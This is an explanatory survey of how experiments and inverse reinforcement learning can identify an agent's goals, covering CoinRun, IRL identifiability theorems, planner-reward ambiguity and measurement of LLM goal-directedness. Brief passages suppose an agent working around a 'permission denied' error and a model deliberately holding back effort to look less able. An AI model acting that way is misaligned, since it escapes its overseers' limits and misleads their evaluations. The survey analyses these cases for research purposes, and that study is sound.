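Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun that ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. Such an agent will often touch the coin by accident. In later work on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the first figure could be mistaken for a sign of fairly strong interest in coins. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and the gap of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

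To estimate how many successes to expect by accident, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would run into the coin if the coin were invisible. Any test that moves a target needs a comparison like this, because the agent may reach the target on its way to something else.

The experimenter also has to decide what to separate the target from. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They put the line in a random place each time so that the agent could not learn to seek a fixed location instead. They then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In mazes where the red line did not block the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. This suggests that colour mattered more to the agent than shape, but the agent might have been seeking yellow gems, yellow things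 in general, or anything that was not red. Further tests would be needed to distinguish these possibilities.

### When the test changes the agent

The calculations so far assume that an intervention changes the agent's situation but not its goals. Help can change the goals too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that rewarding young children for helping makes them less inclined to help unprompted. An experimenter who rewards a child to find out whether the child was after a reward may therefore create the motive the test was meant to detect. Likewise, the woman who gets a crate of tomatoes may keep watering out of gratitude, although she originally wanted only the tomatoes.

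Help can also suppress behaviour without changing the tendency behind it. Epstein (1980), in *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement*, gave pigeons food whether or not they pecked, and they pecked less. When he stopped all food, they resumed pecking, at nearly 200 pecks a minute, before slowing down again in later sessions. Someone who had watched only during the free feeding might have concluded that the birds had lost the tendency to peck. Restoring the original situation after an intervention is an easy way to check for this, because behaviour driven by a goal that was only temporarily satisfied should return.

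Obstacles have a different side effect because the agent may read them as messages. A burst hose and a new padlock on the tap both stop the water. The woman will probably respond to the burst hose by looking for another way to water the plants, but she may take the padlock to mean that the neighbour no longer wants her to use the tap. If she then goes home, the experimenter cannot tell whether she never cared much about the plants or cared about them but thought she was being asked to stop.

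A software agent that meets a "permission denied" error could treat it as a fault to work around or as an order to stop. If it stops, it may still have the goal but be respecting the order. If it works around the error, it may want the outcome badly or may just not have taken the error as an order. To separate the effect of the obstacle from the effect of the message, an experimenter can block the same route once with an obvious breakdown and once with an explicit refusal, and compare what the agent does.

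## What a series of designed environments can identify

The calculations described so far compare a short list of candidate goals, so they miss any goal that is not on the list. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) considers every possible reward function on a given set of states and finds those that fit the agent's behaviour. Infinitely many always fit the behaviour in a single environment. An experimenter can rule out many of them by changing the environment and watching the same agent again. Under strong assumptions, a few well-chosen environments are enough to recover the reward function almost completely.

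### Rewards that fit one environment

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Let $R$ be a list of numbers, one for the reward of arriving at each state. The policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The symbols mean the following:

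- $P_a$ is a table of probabilities with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. It describes where action $a$ leads.
- $P_\pi$ is the same kind of table for an agent that follows its policy.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.8, the agent values a reward one step later at 80% of the same reward now.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The expression $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ equals $R + \gamma P_\pi R + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 R + \dots$, which is the total discounted reward from each state onwards if the agent keeps to its policy.

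The inequality therefore compares where the policy takes the agent with where action $a$ would take it. It holds when the agent could never gain by departing from its policy for one step.

Suppose a corridor has three squares, the agent can only step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. It always steps right. If the right-hand square has a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.8$, the condition reduces to

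$$R_{\text{middle}} \le 1, \qquad R_{\text{left}} \le 0.8 + 0.2\,R_{\text{middle}}.$$

An agent that values only the right-hand square fits these limits, but so does one that values the left-hand square at 0.9, nearly as much as the right-hand one, and the middle square at 0.6.

A reward of 1 on every square fits too. If all states are equally good, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward fits any behaviour in any environment.

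### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity that more experiments could remove from ambiguity that would remain after any number of them.

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, produces an equivalent function. For example, an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states will always behave like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They also prove that if two reward functions still differ after being rescaled to run from 0 to 1, agents with those rewards will behave differently in at least one environment.

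They call this remaining ambiguity, together with the constant reward, representational unidentifiability. They consider it superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. That seems right for predicting what one agent will do, but because of this ambiguity the method cannot show whether one agent wants something more than another does. The added number must also apply to every state, including the finished state. If a finished agent always gets zero, adding a reward to all the other states gives it a reason to delay finishing.

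The constant reward describes an agent that wants nothing in particular, so it raises a different problem from the choice of units. Such an agent may happen to walk to the box every time, just as an agent that wanted the box would. A method guaranteed to recognize the first agent's indifference would misjudge the second. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right reward function only when the agent is not indifferent.

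Experimental unidentifiability is the remaining ambiguity. It arises because the environments tried so far happen not to distinguish between two reward functions, as when the box is always at the end of the corridor.

### Ten experiments for eight states

Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can decide where every action leads from every state. Nobody has that much control over a real environment, but the case shows how few experiments might be enough. The agent needs only two actions.

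The first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs the states so that in each state one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the partner state. If the agent stays in state A when it could move to B, A is worth at least as much as B. The experimenter sees the agent's whole policy, so a single experiment compares all the pairs and eliminates half the states. Repeating this with the remaining states finds the best one. A similar search finds the worst.

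The second stage measures every other state against the best and worst states. The experimenter makes those two states impossible to leave. In any other state, the agent can either stay permanently or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst with probability $1-p$. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the gamble is worth $p$. The agent takes the gamble if its current state is worth less than $p$ and stays if it is worth more.

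Suppose a state is worth 0.3. Four gambles locate it to within 1/16:

| Chance of reaching the best state | What the agent does | Range left for the state's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Gambles | 0 to 1/2 |
| 1/4 | Stays | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 3/8 | Gambles | 1/4 to 3/8 |
| 5/16 | Gambles | 1/4 to 5/16 |

The experimenter can set a different gamble in each state, so the same four experiments measure all the states at once. With eight states, the search for the best state takes three experiments, the search for the worst takes three, and the gambles take four, which makes ten. (Seven would be enough if the experimenter searched for the worst state among the losers of the first round while searching for the best among the winners.) In general, the number of experiments for $d$ states and precision $\varepsilon$ is about

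$$2\log_2 d + \log_2(1/\varepsilon),$$

which is of order $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. For 1,024 states and the same precision, it is only 24.

The gambles serve the same purpose as the increasingly high barriers in the infant experiments, but they work only if the agent maximizes expected reward and knows the odds.

### When the experimenter can only build walls

A more realistic experimenter can put up walls in a maze but can't make a step taken in one corner land the agent in another. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that takes the shortest path to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. The agent may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, $y$, and go through $y$ when that path is no longer than the others. Its behavior in the first maze fits both explanations. Rearranging the walls shows that $y$ is rewarding, and a further arrangement shows that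 the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away.

This last observation says something about the size of the rewards. Suppose the agent stays wherever it goes, collects the reward there at every step, and gets nothing on the way. Going to $y$ then starts the rewards seven steps sooner. With a discount factor of 0.8, the value that Amin and Singh use in their simulations, the choice implies that

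$$R_y \ge 0.8^{7} R_x \approx 0.21\,R_x.$$

The first maze gives an upper limit, because an agent that started at $y$ moved to $x$. Mazes with other distances would bring the two limits closer together.

Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing the next maze when the experimenter can try only some of those available. After each experiment, the experimenter keeps the set of reward functions that fit all the behaviour so far, then picks the maze with the largest guaranteed reduction in that set's volume, whichever remaining reward function is the true one. This rule ranks mazes by their least informative possible result, whereas expected information gain averages over all possible results.

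The greedy rule looks only one experiment ahead, but it can't do much worse than the best plan. Let $V$ be the volume of the reward functions under consideration. Amin and Singh prove that $n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$ greedy experiments rule out at least as much volume, to within $\varepsilon$, as the best plan of $n$ experiments could guarantee. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% of $V$, then 24 greedy experiments match the best plan of five to within that margin. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment never rules out more after other experiments than it would have before them.

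Volume is an imperfect measure of what the observer still doesn't know. A set of reward functions can have a tiny volume but be long in one direction, which would leave the reward of some square almost completely uncertain.

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on simulated agents in a 10 × 10 grid. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest mistake about any square's reward. With only one maze, the error was above 5 even in the best result from 100 random mazes and various settings of the method. After 25 mazes, the average error was 0.27 if the greedy rule chose the mazes and 0.97 if they were random. The greedy rule had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

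An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the smaller rewards, so an observer could easily mistake a square worth 1 for a worthless one. An error of 0.27 is small enough for the observer to tell them apart.

These figures depend partly on how the observer chose one answer from the reward functions that still fitted. The method favoured functions that made the agent's actions clearly better than the alternatives and gave most squares no reward. The preference for few rewards suited this grid, where 94 of the 100 squares had none. When Amin and Singh made that preference too strong, the method began to return functions that gave no square any reward. The greedy rule was also only approximate, because it compared ten sampled mazes in each round instead of every possible maze.

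### Looking for the mistakes that matter

Reducing the volume gives equal weight to every remaining uncertainty, even about squares the agent would never visit. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments in which the observer's uncertainty about the goal would lead to the greatest losses. Their rule is

$$\max_T \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right].$$

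Here $T$ is an environment, $V^{*}_{R,T}$ is the best total reward possible in it under reward function $R$, and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the total reward policy $\pi$ would earn. The average is over the reward functions the observer still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. For each environment, the observer finds the policy with the smallest average loss, then chooses the environment where that smallest loss is largest.

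Suppose the agent wants either box A or box B, and the observer thinks both equally likely. If one path leads to both boxes, the observer can follow it without knowing which box the agent wants, so the expected loss is zero. If the path forks and there is time to reach only one box, the observer will pick the wrong one half the time. The rule therefore selects the fork, where the agent's choice reveals which box it wants. It also avoids unsolvable mazes, because they offer no reward to lose.

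In one test, the agent got a reward of 1 at each of three goal squares and −1 on lava squares. The observer could add or move obstacles and saw two of the agent's routes through each maze. After three mazes, the method had located all three goals and most of the lava. Watching the agent repeatedly in one maze revealed only the nearest goal, because the agent had no reason to go to the others. Random obstacles also failed to reveal all three goals and sometimes blocked the agent completely.

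Kleine Buening and colleagues then ran experiments with simulated robots and a continuous maze. Each method used 50 demonstrations. The observer estimated a reward function, trained a new policy on it, and tested that policy in environments with different walls, gravity or body parts. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to the demonstrator's performance.

| How the observer learned | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
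|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards from chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Estimated rewards from random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Estimated rewards from one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copied the demonstrator's actions in one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and with the swimmer. With the other two robots, random environments did about as well, so the advantage over a single environment came from variety rather than careful selection. Estimating a goal is also not always worthwhile. Copying the swimmer's movements worked better than using any estimate of its reward function, evidently because the changes to its body and surroundings mattered so little.

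The calculation takes a lot of computing power for complicated environments, because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that the estimates of the reward function were unstable.

### What the frequency of mistakes reveals

An agent that always takes the best option shows which option is best but not by how much. An agent that follows the softmax rule reveals more, because it chooses a slightly worse option almost as often as the best one. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out what an observer could learn from such an agent after seeing exactly how often it takes each action in each state.

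Let $f(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that this leads to state $s'$. The number $\lambda$ measures how random the agent's choices are, so it corresponds to $1/\beta$. Cao and colleagues show that the reward functions which fit the behaviour are exactly those of the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

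The function $v(s)$ measures how good the agent's prospects are in state $s$. The observer can give it any values and still get a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. For example, with eight states and four actions there are 32 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the four actions in a state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 24 in total, which leaves eight unknowns free, one per state.

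An agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and it can be hard to tell which. An agent that cared nothing about the future would consider only the immediate reward, so comparing behaviour under two discount factors can separate immediate rewards from later ones. An experimenter may not be able to change how patient an agent is, but can get the same effect by making each step more likely to be the last.

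An observer can also change where actions lead. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward function up to an added constant if their discount factors or the effects of actions differ sufficiently. Unlike Amin and Singh's result, this one also determines the scale of the rewards, because the observer already knows $\lambda$.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to check whether two environments differ enough. With $d$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

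$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2d-1.$$

The left-hand column describes the first environment and the right-hand column the second. The rank is the number of independent equations the two environments provide. There are $2d$ unknown values, one for each state in each environment, and one must stay free because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The matrix doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the experimenter can run this check before the experiment. A similar condition covers three or more environments. But small errors in the estimated effects of actions can change the rank, so the check could be wrong if the experimenter knows those effects only roughly.

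Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to fully identify the reward function if some part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. Suppose a farmer enjoys sunshine for its own sake but can't get more of it. The farmer will plant and harvest just like one who values sunshine only because it helps the crops. To test for the preference, an experimenter would have to give the farmer some influence over the sunshine, for example by offering a sunnier farm with equally good crops.

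### Reward differences that survive

The set of rewards that a series of environments can rule out also depends on which variables the observer includes in the reward function. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, and Cao and colleagues attach them to states and actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also lets the reward depend on the next state, which allows many more rival explanations.

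One source of rivals is potential shaping, which changes a reward function to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state. Suppose $\Phi$ is 10 whenever the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent now gets an extra 9 for picking up the key, pays 1 for each step it keeps it, and pays 10 when it uses it up. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly, whether the agent uses the key soon, late or never. It therefore has no more reason to collect keys than before.

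This holds in every environment with the same discount factor, so moving walls or changing the effects of actions would never reveal the extra rewards. The identification results above avoid this problem because they restrict what the reward can depend on. Someone who uses goals to predict behaviour can treat the two reward functions as the same goal, but they differ in whether the system stores a positive value for keys, and behaviour in these environments can't show which is true.

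A second kind of ambiguity concerns uncertain outcomes. Suppose pressing a button leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. The agent behaves the same way whether the rewards for red and blue are 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5, because the average is 5 in each case. If the experimenter changes the chance of red to 90%, the averages become 9, 1 and 5. An observer who learned the reward function from the original button could therefore be badly wrong about the value of pressing the new one.

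Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one. Then, for any number, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. This kind of ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the present state and action, and not on the next state.

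They also work out how much ambiguity other kinds of evidence leave, assuming unlimited data from one environment:

| Evidence | Differences in reward it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a softmax agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and changes that preserve the average reward of each action |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ in every starting state, and rewards the agent can never reach |
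| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Rewards for impossible events |
| Perfect comparisons of parts of runs | At least the scale of the rewards, and rewards for impossible events |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones for the same reason that a softmax agent reveals more than an optimal one. A perfect judge's choices show only which run is better. A judge who makes known kinds of mistakes makes them more often when two runs are close, so how often the judge picks each run also shows how close they are. This advantage disappears if the observer doesn't know how the judge makes mistakes.

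The remaining ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. An observer who only wants to reproduce good behaviour in the same environment can usually use any reward function that fits the evidence. But the ambiguity matters if the observer wants to predict what the agent will do when circumstances change. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two kinds of evidence reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out reward functions that the other doesn't. Most of the kinds they studied leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

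### Adding a known reward

An experimenter can also leave the environment alone and change the agent's task. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write a person's total reward as

$$Y = \theta + R,$$

where $R$ is the reward for the current task and $\theta$ is what the person cares about in every task. A driver may have the task of parallel parking, for example, but also care about not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The observer knows $R$ and wants to find $\theta$.

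The method gives the person a choice in each state between staying and moving to a reference state, which has a reward of zero. The experimenter adds a known task reward for staying. If the person stays when the added reward is −0.4 but leaves when it is −0.5, the state is worth between 0.4 and 0.5 to that person. Halving the range each time gives precision $\varepsilon$ after about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ demonstrations, however many states there are, because the experimenter can adjust all the states at once. Because the added reward is known, it also fixes the scale of $\theta$.

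If someone else chooses the tasks, the observer may never see the ones that would identify $\theta$. Amin and colleagues show that a system can still learn to act well on the person's behalf if the person demonstrates the right behaviour after each serious mistake. For any sequence of tasks, their algorithm makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ such mistakes, where $d$ is the number of unknown numbers in the reward function.

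This nearly separates an assigned goal from an intrinsic one, but it requires the assigned reward to be a known number that is added to the agent's intrinsic reward. A written instruction doesn't specify such a number.

### The assumptions

The results assume different things about the agent and the evidence:

| Source | How the agent chooses | What its reward depends on | What the observer sees |
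|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Always optimally | State | The whole policy, or routes in some simulations |
| Cao and colleagues; Rolland and colleagues | Softmax, with known randomness | State and action | The exact policy in each environment |
| Skalse and colleagues | Optimally or by softmax, depending on the evidence | State, action and next state | Unlimited data |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, in the small maze | Softmax | State | Two routes per maze |
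| Amin and colleagues | Always optimally | State, plus a known task reward | How much time the agent spends in each state |

They also share several assumptions. The observer's list of states must include every distinction the agent cares about, including any history that affects the reward. The agent must understand each environment well enough to plan in it, and the observer must know how the environment works or at least have a simulator of it. In most of the calculations the observer also needs to know the discount factor, although Amin and Singh's pairs and gambles work with any value. The agent's own reward function must stay the same throughout the series.

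The data can sometimes show that this last assumption, that the agent's goal stays the same across environments, is false. If an agent wants A in one environment and B in the next, a single reward function may not explain both policies. In that case, the equations in Cao and colleagues' calculation have no solution. In Amin and Singh's calculation, a constant reward always remains as a possible explanation, so an agent that changes its goal between experiments can look like an agent that has none.

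## What behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose an agent walks up to a box and leaves without opening it. It may not want what is inside, or it may want the contents but plan badly, believe the box is empty, or be unable to lift the lid. An observer can test some of these explanations with further interventions. Others would fit the agent's behaviour under every intervention, and the observer could rule them out only by making an extra assumption or examining the agent's internals.

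Identification results for inverse reinforcement learning avoid most of this problem by assuming that the agent chooses in a known way and understands its environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that even then, behaviour in one environment cannot reveal whether the reward has been changed by potential shaping. Changing the environment can remove much of that ambiguity, but it helps much less if the observer does not know how the agent chooses.

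### Planning well, or planning in reverse

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and must infer both parts from it.

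The policy alone does not rule out any reward function. For any $R$, some possible planner produces the observed policy, because a planner could produce that policy whatever the agent wants.

A less artificial rival is the reversed planner. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R).$$

An agent that wants the box and plans well therefore takes the same steps as an agent that hates the box and always makes the worst possible plan. Adding barriers, moving boxes or giving gifts will not help an observer tell them apart, because the equation holds in every environment. The softmax rule has the same symmetry, because changing the signs of $\beta$ and of every $Q$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers who use the rule avoid the problem by assuming that $\beta$ is not negative.

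All five of these descriptions fit an agent that always goes to the box by the shortest route:

| How the agent chooses | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Makes the best plan | To be at the box |
| Makes the worst plan | To stay away from the box |
| Follows a fixed rule, whatever it wants | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To take exactly the actions it does take |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid exactly the actions it does take |

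Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate. Each of them copies the whole policy into either the planner or the reward function.

Amin and Singh proved that different reward functions lead to different behaviour in some environment, but their proof applies only to agents that always choose optimally. If the planner is unknown, even a record of what the agent would do in every situation is consistent with all five descriptions. Whatever policy someone trying to help the agent follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

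### Does the simplest explanation win?

When experiments cannot separate two theories, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. By this measure, reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few symbols. The degenerate pairs are also short. Anyone with a planner and a reward function can compute the policy from them, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A degenerate pair comes close to this minimum because it adds almost nothing to the policy.

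They then argue that the description people would consider reasonable is much longer, because it would have to specify every human bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the outcome. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does not help either, because one degenerate pair could apply in half of the states and another in the rest.

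The claim that the reasonable description is longer than its rivals is only a conjecture, and there is a good reply to it. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it may generate it from human desires and biases. Each degenerate pair would then have to include that program and add something to it, which would make it slightly longer than the reasonable pair. The original argument may also be too broad, because it would count against relying on simplicity in physics. Physicists could describe the universe with trivial laws and a complete list of events, yet favouring simple theories still works well for them.

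The reply is weaker against the reversed planner. Such calculations usually halve a description's prior probability for each extra bit of length, so if the rational agent's description were ten bits shorter, that agent would be about a thousand times as likely as its opposite. But how much the lengths differ, and even which description is shorter, depends on the programming language.

Experiments cannot decide between the two theories because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, data never change the relative probability of theories that make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict the agent need not choose between them. Under either theory, the agent goes round the wall and stays put when someone hands it the box, so reaching the box is a goal in the predictive sense. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes predicting an agent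 from satisfying its preferences. Someone who wants to satisfy them has to know whether to hand over the box or take it away.

The assumption that the agent is better than chance at getting what it wants rules out the reversed planner. People make many such assumptions about each other, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people cannot have learned them from observation alone. This assumption is mild, but deciding which of a person's odd choices are mistakes and which are tastes takes stronger ones, which people do not all share. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

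### What the agent believes

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict what an AI system will do in a new situation if the observer knows what it is trying to maximize but not how it thinks the world works. They assume that the AI always makes the best decision according to its internal model of the world, and that this model is exactly right about the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched the AI.

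Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to make as many patients healthy as possible. Patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can see. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two models of the world that make the same predictions about everything that happens without the drug.

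| Patient type | Good blood pressure without the drug? | What works without the drug | What works with the drug, first model | What works with the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | No | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | No | A | B | A |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | B | A |
| **Healthy after treatment A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Healthy after treatment B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

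An AI with either model will choose treatment B before the drug arrives. Afterwards, an AI with the first model will stay with B and an AI with the second will switch to A. An observer could easily mistake the switch for a change of goal, although the only goal of both AIs is healthy patients.

The observer can still set some limits. The 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure should respond as before, so treatment A will work for at least 20% of all patients and treatment B for at least 40%. The other 60% could respond in any way. So with the drug, treatment A's success rate is between 20% and 80%, and treatment B's is between 40% and 100%. The AI might believe B's advantage over A is anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

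The main theorem turns this reasoning into a general test. Suppose an intervention fixes some variable at the value $z$. The observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ would beat it even if every case not yet seen at that value went as badly as possible for $d$ and as well as possible for $d^*$. For an outcome $Y$ that is 1 for a healthy patient and 0 otherwise, and with no further information about the patient, the condition is

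$$P_d(Y=1, z) > P_{d^*}(Y=1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

Treatment A could be ruled out only if 0.4 were greater than 0.2 + 0.6, and B only if 0.2 were greater than 0.4 + 0.6. Neither is true. If nearly everyone had started with good blood pressure, the unknown part would be small and the old behaviour would reveal much more.

More interventions help. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits get tighter when the observer has watched the AI in several environments that the AI understands. The most direct experiment is to give the drug to some patients, let the AI learn the results, and see which treatment it chooses. But the intervention has to be specific. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

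The limits also depend on how much the observer knows about the goal. Suppose the AI has formed its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that at least 90% of the patients who are healthy according to the official test would also count as healthy to the AI. The range for B's advantage is then −0.64 to 0.82, instead of −0.4 to 0.8. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, the range is −1 to 1, the widest possible.

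Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour at all. Bellot and colleagues prove that this is true of whether an AI considers its decisions fair, if fairness means that the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Whatever the AI does, it could believe that its decision is perfectly fair.

### What the agent can do

Infants of 9 months already respond differently to an adult who won't hand over a toy and one who can't. A language model that builds a poor tower out of blocks may likewise be unable to do better, or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how much of its ability a model uses for the goal in its prompt:

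$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score of random choices}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{score of random choices}}.$$

A value of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if the result was poor. A value of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the experimenters asked the model only to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors in that test to simulate which blocks it would have chosen for the tower if it had measured as carefully as it did in that test. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulation predicts 17 cm, and the model builds a 16 cm tower. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15),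 or 0.5.

All the models took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least one task. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the same method would work on newer ones.

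The method can also give a model a high score for goal-directedness when it does a task imperfectly. In another task, the experimenters told the models the block heights and asked for two towers of nearly equal height, while occasionally interfering with their actions. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted.

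Further tests can therefore distinguish inability from lack of effort if the model tries harder on the short tasks than on the long one. A model that held back equally on both would appear less able and more goal-directed than it is. The model must also understand how the short tasks fit together, or poor planning will look like lack of effort.

A low score doesn't show that the model is aimless either, because the model might be pursuing another goal effectively. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times.

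### How finely to describe the goal

An observer who knows how an agent plans, what it believes and what it can do still has to decide how to describe its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this description can be objective, and they give several cases in which a candidate goal makes no difference to behaviour. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander, so it looks like a mouse that wants nothing. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse that wants to fall in has no reason to act differently from any other mouse.

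Interventions can deal with these cases. An experimenter could put cheese in the maze, or open a path that avoids the black hole.

An agent's goals are harder to infer when other agents are present. If two mice are competing for some cheese and one walks away, that mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the computation this takes can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Blocking the rival's view might be an easier way to find out. If the mouse walks away only when its rival can see it, it is probably bluffing.

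No set of experiments can cover every way of refining a goal. A buyer may want cheese and olives together but not cheese alone, or may be as happy with the legal rights to a cheese as with the cheese itself. The observer has to choose which distinctions to test, but that choice does not determine the answer. Two observers who test whether a buyer cares about legal ownership should get the same result, even if only one thought the question worth asking.

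### Learning about an agent by assigning it goals

One way to learn how an agent plans is to give it a goal and see how well it does, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate $\beta$. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an early method that goes further by adjusting a softmax planner to fit an agent with systematic biases.

An observer who knows an agent's goals can also use its behaviour to infer its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that respond almost optimally to a whole family of small changes in their environment. If the observer knows what such an agent is trying to maximize, the agent's responses almost always determine, to within a small error, its causal model of everything that affects its success.

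The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose drug A can cure only patients with a hidden condition, and drug B only patients without it. The experimenter varies the proportion of patients who have the condition and tells the agent each proportion. If the agent switches from B to A at 40%, it must consider the drugs equally good at that point. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the cure rates it expects among the patients each drug can help. Then $0.4\,c_A = 0.6\,c_B$, so the agent believes that A's cure rate is 1.5 times B's.

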